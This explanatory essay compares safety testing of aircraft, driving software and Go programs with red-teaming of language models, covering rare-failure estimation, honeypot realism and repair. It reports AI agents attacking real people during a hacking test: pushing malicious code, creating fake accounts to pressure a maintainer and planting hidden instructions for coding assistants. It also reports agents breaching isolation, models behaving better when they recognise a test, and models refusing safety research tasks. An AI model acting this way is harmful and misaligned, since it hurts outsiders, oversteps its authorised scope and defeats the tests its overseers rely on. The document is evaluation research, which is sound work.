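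The savings shrink when an event can happen in more ways, and training isn't worthwhile for common events. Real misbehavior is probably more like the multi-token events, since a model can phrase harmful advice in many ways. The first row also favors the new method because it compares it with simply counting how often a token appears. Yang and colleagues chose single tokens because a tester can measure their rates accurately by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to the token during ordinary outputs, which is much more efficient than counting.

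### Moving effort between half-written answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists developed in the 1990s for simulations. The method leaves the model unchanged. The model writes many answers in parallel, and at regular intervals the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in small groups and removes some from large ones.

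Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them are in a group that looks dangerous. The method can replace those ten with 500 copies, each with a weight of 1/50,000, and reduce the other 990 to 500. The dangerous group still has a total weight of 1%, but it now gets half of the computing time. Once all the answers are finished, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed answers. This estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, although poor groups make it less precise.

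A harmfulness score is a poor guide early in an answer, because the first few words rarely show whether the answer will be harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped the answers first by the model's activations and later by the score. In a test with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, one prompt led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling. Using only the harmfulness score was less than half as efficient as random sampling, and random groups were even less efficient.

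They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on harmful requests with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. The method's estimates were closer to the true rates than those of two methods that use importance sampling or a related technique. But random sampling already works well at these rates. For a request that succeeded 2.6% of the time, the method's estimates from 1,024 samples had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for random sampling by the usual formula. The method had a clear advantage only at the lowest rate.

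Liu and colleagues' method has a practical benefit when the definition of failure changes. In one story experiment, they loosened the definition of "toxic" and reused the samples they already had. At the loosest definition, most of their estimates stayed within about 2% of the true rate, while the two competing methods' estimates were about 60% too low. Those methods had concentrated on outputs that met the original definition.

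### Extrapolating from a model that refuses less

Pernice and Aranguri start with the original Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" version, in which someone has removed the internal feature that makes the model refuse harmful requests. At each token, they mix the two versions' logits in proportions set by a number $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the abliterated model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original.

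They found that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly a straight line in $\alpha$ once the rate is below 50%. If a mixture with $\alpha = 0.4$ complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, and one with $\alpha = 0.55$ complies 1% of the time, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.15 increase in $\alpha$. Extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original model. A few hundred samples are enough to fit the line.

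Pernice and Aranguri report that their method sorts prompts using up to 30 times fewer samples than random sampling, but this figure does not apply to measuring failure rates. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The sorting requires a judge model that almost never mistakes a refusal for compliance. If the judge made this mistake on one refusal in 100,000, 63% of the requests that the model always refuses would appear to have succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts.

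Like DeepMind's use of weaker agents, this method and the one by Yang and colleagues study rare failures through a version of the system that fails more often. If that version fails in different ways from the original, importance sampling corrects for the difference, provided the samples include every important kind of failure. Extrapolation has no such correction, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings. In their experiments, however, extrapolation sorted the prompts better than importance sampling from the abliterated model.

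### The case for using model internals

ARC is interested in activations because any estimator that needs examples of failure requires finding them first, and some failures may be practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular 256-bit output, but anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability of that output at about one in $2^{256}$.

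Wu and Hilton are especially concerned about a model that behaves well in tests and misbehaves only when it detects that it is in real use. A tester may be unable to write an input realistic enough to trigger the misbehavior. They suggest defining a very broad distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive in real use, then estimating the rate of catastrophic behavior over that distribution.

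Better estimates could also help with training. Developers already use *adversarial training*, in which they search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. If an estimator worked without examples of failure, developers could train the model to lower the estimate, which might remove failures that no search had found.

So far, the experiments give this argument only modest support. Input search beat both activation methods in ARC's tests. From the one-layer model to the four-layer model, the typical error of recombined activations grew from a factor of 7 to a factor of 9, while the random walk's fell from 6 to 5. Giving the recombination method many more samples did not close the gap, which suggests that the two parts of an activation are not independent. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method improves on recombination in some respects, but it also relies on an approximate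 model of the activations.

The results of Liu and colleagues are more encouraging, since they learned more about where an unfinished answer was heading from activations than from the harmfulness score. Parulekar and Liu also describe 2026 work by Hilton and others, who estimated the outputs of simple neural networks by calculation, without running them on any inputs. This was sometimes more accurate than random sampling, even for rare outputs. However, those networks had random weights, and trained networks have structure that is much harder to describe mathematically.

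All the activation-based estimates of rates below one in 100,000 come from models with at most four layers, given strings of unrelated tokens. Each failure is a single output token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could define broader failures, for example by checking whether code contains a bug. At such low failure rates, however, the second model's false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures.

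## What does a found failure prove, and what does finding none prove?

A found failure proves that the system can fail in the simulated conditions. Before changing the system, an engineer needs to know whether a better system would have avoided the failure and whether those conditions could occur outside the test.

### Three filters for unavoidable crashes

One way to filter failures is by likelihood. The search in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* ranks crashes higher if they need only mild disturbances, so a crash caused by a car swerving into the lane at the last moment ranks low. But a likely crash can still be unavoidable. Corso and colleagues used a search that penalized unlikely movements and sensor errors to test a car approaching a crosswalk. In most of the crashes the search found, the car was not at fault. In one, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into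 its side.

They then built responsibility into the search using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS defines a minimum safe distance. For a car moving at speed $v_1$ behind something moving at $v_2$ in the same direction, the distance is

$$d = v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

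or zero if this is negative. Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the most the car may accelerate during that time, $b_{\min}$ is how hard it must then brake, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the other party can brake. With the study's settings, which include a response time of zero, a car moving at 10 meters per second must start braking at least 7.3 meters before a stationary obstacle.

The new search counted a crash as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the time. It also scored scenarios by how much of the time the car broke the rules, instead of by miss distance. Corso and colleagues drew 1,000 scenarios from each version of the search. In every crash the new version recorded, the car had broken the rules, usually for more than a quarter of the time. In one case, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead.

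The RSS rules apply to a car's response only once a collision is imminent, so a car that approached a blind crossing too fast and then braked as hard as the rules require could escape blame.

A third filter requires that a safe maneuver exist. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, by Rempe, Philion and colleagues, describes STRIVE, a tool that starts from recorded traffic and changes the other vehicles' movements until the car driven by the tested software crashes. STRIVE then keeps those movements and searches for a path that would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. For one driving program, it found a safe path in 86.8% of the crashes. Safe paths were hardest to find for crashes from behind, often because the driver behind was careless.

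The second search uses advance information about what every other vehicle will do, so it may find an escape that no driver could have foreseen. It may also miss an escape that exists. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) apply a similar filter, keeping a failure only if an expert driver can recover from the same position, speed and direction. In their experiments, the expert driver is a program with full knowledge of the track.

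Strict filters can remove real failures too. STRIVE penalizes movements that are unlikely according to a model of recorded traffic, but the recordings contained no collisions. A strong penalty made it difficult to cause any crash, so Rempe and colleagues relaxed it for the vehicle closest to colliding.

### Failures that belong to the test

A crash can pass all three filters and still be the fault of the testing setup, like the script errors in the Dawn trial. Engineers can look for the cause by replaying the failure and changing one part of the test at a time:

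1. Repeat the test unchanged. If the failure does not recur, chance or timing played a part, as in many of the pedestrian crashes that researchers found in Apollo.
2. Keep the recording and have a person check the verdict. This catches errors by the script or the judge.
3. Run the same scenario in a more detailed simulator or on a test track. A crash that depends on another car changing speed instantly will disappear once the simulator limits acceleration.
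4. Put the tested part back into the complete system. A faulty curve from a trajectory predictor matters less if the rest of the flight management system rejects it.

A failure that disappears in the third step may still be real. A more detailed simulator changes the timing slightly, which can turn a failure near the failure boundary into a success. The tester should also try close variants of the scenario. If none of them fails, the original failure was probably caused by an error in the simpler simulator.

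### Cherry-picked prompts

A language model can almost always decline a request, so a safe response nearly always exists. Critics of red-teaming results more often object that the tester cherry-picked an input no ordinary user would send.

Roger (2025), in *An actually good realism constraint for honeypots using seeds*, argues that both usual answers to this objection fail. (A honeypot is a test that tempts a model to misbehave.) One answer is to require that inputs look realistic. But a log with 20 timestamps, each precise to the millisecond, has $10^{60}$ versions that differ only in their milliseconds and look equally realistic. Roger would not be surprised if some carefully chosen set of timestamps made a model misbehave, and a reader could not tell that anyone had chosen them.

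The other answer, requiring that inputs be likely, is hard to apply because any exact log is extremely unlikely, even one that a real user sends. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary inputs would also allow the chosen timestamps. Even short prompts have this problem. Roger estimates that a typical prompt from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has a probability of about one in a billion among prompts of its own kind. If one such prompt causes a failure, we can't tell from its probability whether a million similar prompts would include another that causes one.

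Roger instead proposes asking whether equally bad behavior would appear in natural use. A developer would train a model to imitate harmless users and generate each input from a numbered random seed. If the developer expects a million real inputs, the tester may use only the inputs from seeds 1 to 1,000,000. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs should appear about ten times among them. One that occurs once in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing, the same as in the real deployment.

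Searching a million seeds one by one would be slow, so Roger suggests splitting each seed in two. One seed from 1 to 1,000 produces the first half of an input, and another from 1 to 1,000 produces the second half. There are still a million combinations, but the tester can read the 1,000 first halves, pick the most promising one and try its 1,000 continuations.

The proposal depends on imitating users accurately, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic. It also leaves out people who try to make the model misbehave. A developer worried about them has good reason to study inputs that no ordinary user would send.

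### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on a hacking challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

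In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer never accepted the code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had chosen the task to provoke an attack, so it was not cherry-picked. But the test conditions did contribute, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that the challenge was also misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use.

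Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", which suggested it attacked them because it took them for part of the exercise. UK AISI investigated this and summarized the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

During a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the history of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary while another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of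 nine levels of editing. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. Preparing a further attack also counted as continuing. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

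Evidence that the maintainer was real changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, which suggests that lacking this evidence was not the only reason it attacked. An explicit prohibition worked much better, but not reliably.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favors conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the fact that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file.

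The replays were simulated, so Mythos 5 might have ignored the edits because it recognized the simulation. The researchers think this had little effect on their main findings. In a related set of simulations, Mythos 5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The replays also began with the attack already under way, so they can't show whether Mythos 5 would have started it if it had had the right information from the beginning, or if the challenge had been solvable.

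### When a search finds nothing

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
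| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

The last two models both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but it also often suspected that its alignment was being tested, and it might behave differently without that suspicion.

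A refusal can also hide a failure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models often refused to work on the research, and the refused tasks can't show whether those models would have sabotaged it if they had accepted.

A search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan did not cover a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

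Random sampling bounds the failure rate even when nobody knows where the failures are. Suppose a system faces a million equally likely scenarios, and a tester runs 10,000 different ones without a failure. If the tester chose them at random, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If a guided search chose them, the tester can be certain only that those 10,000 scenarios are safe, and the other 99% could all fail. Failures that widespread are improbable for most real systems, but the tester needs knowledge of the system or the search to conclude that.

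One way to get that knowledge is to try the search on systems with known defects. In the auditing experiment, one agent found the model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and many agents together found it 42% of the time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a similar goal. If the search is equally good at finding it, that chance falls only to 47% when one agent finds nothing, and to 37% when the group finds nothing. Real defects may also be harder to find than planted ones.

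A tester who wants to bound the failure rate can reserve part of the budget for random tests, as Uesato and colleagues suggested, or use importance sampling to correct for the search's bias toward failures.

### Coverage and stopping rules

Testers often also report *coverage*, a measure of how much of the input space their tests have reached. One measure counts the combinations of settings tested. Ten on/off conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests include every pair of settings. They will reveal any failure that two settings are enough to cause, but they may miss one that needs three.

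Another measure is the largest gap between tests. This can support a proof if the tester knows how fast the score can change. Suppose that moving an aircraft's starting position by one foot never changes the miss distance by more than two feet, and every possible start lies within 50 feet of a tested one. If the aircraft miss each other by more than 600 feet in every test, they miss by more than 500 feet from every possible start. But the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The score can also jump suddenly when software switches between decisions, as the underwater vehicle's does, and then the proof no longer holds.

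Testers of language models often measure coverage with a list of topics and attack styles. Covering the whole list shows that they tried every category, but this measure treats a few prompts as representative of each category.

Coverage can also help a tester decide when to stop, for example when new tests no longer reveal new kinds of failure. For random tests, a standard way to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If two kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance is about 0.2%. This estimate does not work for a guided search, which may have stopped finding new kinds because it is stuck, as happened to Li and colleagues' search of Apollo.

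Other stopping rules depend on the precision of the estimate. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. The tester should choose the rule in advance. Suppose a system fails at exactly the maximum allowed rate, and the tester plans just enough random tests that a run with no failures would put the rate at or below that limit with 95% confidence. The system has a 5% chance of passing them all. If the tester starts again after every failure, the chance of a clean run within ten attempts is 40%.

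### Does retraining remove the whole class of failures?

Developers can use the failures they find to improve a system, but they then need to check whether it also avoids other failures. Zhong and colleagues tested their retrained driving network only on other crashes from the same situation, and it avoided most of them. Biagiola and Tonella had the expert program drive from the starting points where a network had failed, and retrained the network on those drives. They then tested it on separate tracks, where its success rate was on average up to three times as high as before.

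Rempe and colleagues used STRIVE's crashes to adjust the settings of a driving program, such as its maximum speed, and then tested it on new scenes, including ordinary driving.

| Version of the program | Collisions in difficult scenes | Collisions in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted on ordinary scenes only | 68.6% | 4.6% |
| Adjusted on both kinds of scene | 51.4% | 6.0% |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 54.3% | 4.6% |

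Adjusting one group of settings for both kinds of scene made the program too aggressive in ordinary traffic. Adding a second group, with a small network to decide when to use it, kept most of the benefit and avoided this problem. The difficult test set may have been small, since the percentages match 24, 18 and 19 collisions in 35 scenes.

One class of failures remained because the program could not change lanes. In most of the head-on and rear-end scenarios, it crashed with every combination of settings, but the engineers could tell from the pattern of crashes which ability was missing.

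A language model that stops a bad behavior after adversarial training may still show it when a prompt neither resembles the training examples nor looks like a test. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The drop is hard to interpret because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

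Roger suspects that training on failures from simulated ordinary use would generalize much better than training on the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks produce, but has not tested this. A fair test would need a new search after the training, preferably with a different method, because a model that passes the old prompts may have learned to handle only those. When researchers retrained Go programs against a known attack, new attacks could still beat the programs.

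## What changes when no physical dynamics bound the failures?

A developer who repairs one failure needs to know which untested inputs the repair also covers. For aircraft and cars, the developer can work out part of this from the laws of motion. Nothing similar limits the inputs to a language model, so the comparison between simulation testing and red-teaming is weakest here.

### What the laws of motion rule out

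Lee and colleagues describe each aircraft in their simulator by seven numbers: airspeed, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, and the roll, pitch and heading angles. Three more numbers describe what the pilot is trying to do. The simulator updates all of them once a second, and because an aircraft's acceleration is limited, each state is close to the one before.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level, 350 feet apart vertically, and neither can accelerate up or down at more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. In five seconds, each can leave its level path by at most

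$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8 \cdot 5^2 = 100 \text{ feet},$$

so at least 150 feet of vertical separation remain. A near mid-air collision within five seconds is impossible, whatever the pilots and the software do. This calculation covers infinitely many scenarios without a single test. Physical dynamics bound the failure set in this sense: every failure lies within known ranges of position, speed and acceleration, and a scenario very close to a clearly safe one is usually safe too.

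A prompt is a string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token prompts is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100},$$

and no law rules any of them out. A tester can count the tokens in which two prompts differ, but that number says little about how differently a model will respond. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, while the same request in English and Japanese may have no words in common. Each 20-token prompt has about two million neighbors that differ from it in a single token, and a safe answer to the prompt proves nothing about any of them.

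The huge number of possible prompts is the weaker half of this argument. If each of the 200 numbers in the earlier aircraft example can take 100 values, there are $10^{400}$ possible scenarios, far more than there are 20-token prompts. Random sampling works equally well for both, because its error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

The missing measure of nearness matters more, but some methods work without one. Lee and colleagues point out that nearness can be unclear in simulators too, when a state mixes many variables of different types and scales. Their search of ACAS X used random seeds, which have no useful measure of nearness, and it still worked by building on promising sequences. A red team can extend a conversation piece by piece in the same way. Without a measure of nearness, a search can still find failures, but a tester can't use the tested inputs to show that the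 untested ones are safe.

### Changing inputs and unclear limits

The disturbance model for aircraft came from radar data and goes out of date slowly. Lee and colleagues expected air traffic to grow significantly, which would make some encounters more common. But unlike pilots of other aircraft, who don't study a collision avoidance system to learn how to defeat it, people who attack AI models look for ways to defeat them and adjust each prompt based on the last answer. A prompt that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing yesterday may be common tomorrow if someone posts it online. Importance sampling needs the real probability of each input, and a prompt's probability can change because it caused a failure.

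Roger argues that current searches for bad behavior do a poor job of limiting which inputs count. Some allow any input, so they find plenty of failures but reveal little about what ordinary users will encounter. Others accept only inputs that seem natural. The failures they find are more relevant, but "natural" is so vague that researchers can't compare methods or agree on which examples are fair.

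A company can also confine a vehicle to declared operating conditions. If a driverless taxi stays inside a mapped area and stops in heavy snow, testers can leave out conditions beyond those limits. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any text, but a language model can also be given a narrow job, such as answering navigation requests in a car. Some software, often another model, then has to decide which requests qualify, and an unusual prompt may get past it.

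Failures are also easier to define for aircraft. Two engineers who check the same flight paths for a near collision will reach the same verdict, because they are measuring a distance. A search can exploit the mistakes a judge makes when rating text, which it can't do when the test is a measured distance.

### Models that recognize a test

An autopilot gives the same command for the same sensor readings, whether the readings are simulated or real. In principle, a language model also produces the same probabilities for the same text. But simulated conversations and workplaces are seldom identical to real ones, and because a model's training data contains many descriptions of AI tests, the model may detect the differences.

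OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 also often suspected that it was being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. The measured failure rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. If the model recognizes every test, the measured rate will be zero however many tests the developer runs. Importance sampling can't correct this if the tests never include inputs that the model mistakes for real tasks, just as it couldn't correct for the missing fog.

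Ordinary software can recognize a test as well. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Engineers wrote that detection deliberately, and someone who inspected the code could find it. A language model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it.

An AI agent may also be able to act on the test itself. A collision avoidance system only advises a pilot, so it can't reach the program that scores it, but an agent with a command line sometimes can. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked an outside platform.

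### Are physical systems really so limited?

Many cars and robots steer by camera, and images are at least as open-ended as text. There are about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible grayscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades.

Testers don't have to search those images one pixel at a time. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, search the surroundings instead. They describe the environment by a set of parameters $\phi$ with a known probability density $p_0(\phi)$. A renderer turns the parameters into camera images, the robot acts on them, and the simulator returns a cost $J$. A failure is any run whose cost reaches a threshold $J^*$. The search draws environments in proportion to

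$$p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\phi)]_+},$$

where the bracket keeps a positive shortfall as it is and flattens negative values. An environment whose cost falls 5 short of the threshold counts for about 1/150 of an equally likely one that just reaches it. The search therefore favors environments that are both plausible and harmful. It starts from ordinary conditions and increases the weight on harm gradually, so that it doesn't settle on one kind of failure too early.

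The renderer also lets Dawson and colleagues calculate how a small change in the surroundings would affect the value of the cost function, even though the robot sees only images. They alternate between finding failures and adjusting the controller, because after each adjustment the old failures are a poor guide to the controller's weaknesses. In hardware tests, these adjustments made a camera-based controller up to five times safer.

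This works because a short physical description determines what the camera sees. Red teams have tried something similar with text, as in the search that described navigation requests by 13 features. But a language model has to turn that description into words, and two prompts with the same description may get very different answers. Physical descriptions don't cover every image either, since researchers can make image classifiers fail by altering individual pixels in ways that no renderer would produce.

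Simulators also leave out real hazards, such as the sensor noise missing from Lee and colleagues' tests, so the short list of variables was partly the testers' choice. A real aircraft can fail in ways that aren't on the list, though the laws of motion still apply. A broken sensor can cause a wrong order, but it can't make an airliner change altitude by 1,000 feet in a second.

One limit on prompts is the context length, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. This helps a tester little, because a context length of one million tokens still allows $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ inputs.

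Natural use limits the possible inputs much more tightly. Roger estimates that a typical AdvBench request has a probability of about one in a billion among similar requests, which corresponds to roughly a billion equally likely requests. A 12-token string could take $10^{60}$ forms, so nearly all possible strings are irrelevant to ordinary use. The limit loosens as the text gets longer. A sequence of ten such independent requests already has $10^{90}$ likely combinations, and an AI agent's working history can be much longer than that. Roger's proposal for sampling realistic inputs extends to conversations with many turns, but the tester then has to train a model to imitate the agent's surroundings as well as its users, which is harder.

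Testers can also search over a short list of situational factors that might matter, instead of over all possible text. Suppose they list 12, such as whether the model has internet access or whether its instructions conflict with its task. If each is either present or absent, there are 4,096 combinations, and running 100 conversations for each would take about 410,000 tests, which is a lot but possible. These tests can show which situations are dangerous if the list includes the factors that matter, but they can't rule out a failure that depends on an unusual phrase. The activation-space methods of Parulekar and Liu restore a measure of nearness by working with the model's internal numbers, but so far only on very small models.

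### Go programs and the cyclic attack

With language models, it is hard to tell which of these differences makes failures so persistent. The game of Go lacks several of them. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rules are exact, so a simulated game is a real game and nobody needs a judge to decide who lost. A player has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass. But Go has no physics to make outcomes change smoothly, so one misplaced stone can lose a player a quarter of the board.

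The best Go programs are neural networks that learned mainly by playing against themselves. KataGo, the strongest open-source one, uses a network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search to try out continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, and KataGo is superhuman with as few as 64. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

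*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. The attack also worked when KataGo had ten million visits.

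The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a loop of stones around some of the attacker's stones. KataGo wrongly rates the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. A Go expert on the team learned to carry out this *cyclic attack* without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). No measured win rate supports his claim. Still, the best human player needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, so a program's average strength is a poor guide to its worst games.

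### Three attempts at repair

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues that Go should be a favorable case for repair because the programs play far better than people, the attacker has few options, and defending against attacks doesn't conflict with the program's main goal of winning. The cyclic attack is also so regular that people can easily teach beginners to defend against it. The team tested three repairs, each time training new attackers against the repaired program.

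KataGo's developers had already started the first repair in December 2022, by beginning well under 1% of its practice games from positions based on the attack. The original attacker stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues trained a modified attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits it won 27%, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack to the practice games. Another attacker, which used a larger loop, then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

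For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against. The attacker from the final round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a transformer, the design behind most language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network mostly combines information from neighboring points, so it might have trouble judging a loop that crosses much of the board, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

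| KataGo or similar program | Games won by a newly trained attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, before any repair | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice from positions like those in the attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The first row used much less search, so the table understates how vulnerable the unrepaired network was. The repairs did increase the computing power needed for an attack. One attacker trained separately against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Attackers still had the advantage, since this one needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked.

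Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the same loop. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn the defenses to many of them separately. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it won less often with more search.

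A defense against one fixed attack is easy to build, so results against fixed attacks can overstate how robust a system is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Lin and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games from the original attackers and did not train a new attacker against their network. Their experiment also bears on the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues had suggested self-play as the likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions the attack uses. But both of Ju and colleagues' networks learned from human games, and the attack still succeeded 70% of the time against the purely convolutional one, which suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation.

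David Wu, who created KataGo, says in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. A fight over a loop can differ in the loop's size, the number of empty points around each group and many other details, and these combine into far more cases than anyone can add to the training data. Human players usually need only a few examples to understand the idea.

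KataGo has since adopted a transformer design of its own. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the new networks give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. The attack results above are for earlier networks, so they don't show how vulnerable the new ones are.

### Missing physics or learning itself?

The Go results show that failures can persist even when failure is clearly defined, the simulator is realistic and no open-ended language is involved. Separating the effect of missing physics from the effect of learning requires a comparison with other systems, because Go programs have no physics and also learn from examples.

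| System | What limits the scenarios | What counts as a failure | Evidence on repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered collision avoidance | Laws of motion | Aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Developers can rewrite the rule that failed |
| Learned robot control | Laws of motion | Cost above a threshold | Up to five times safer in hardware tests |
| Go programs | Exact rules and at most 362 options per turn | A lost game | New attackers won 42% to 78% of games |
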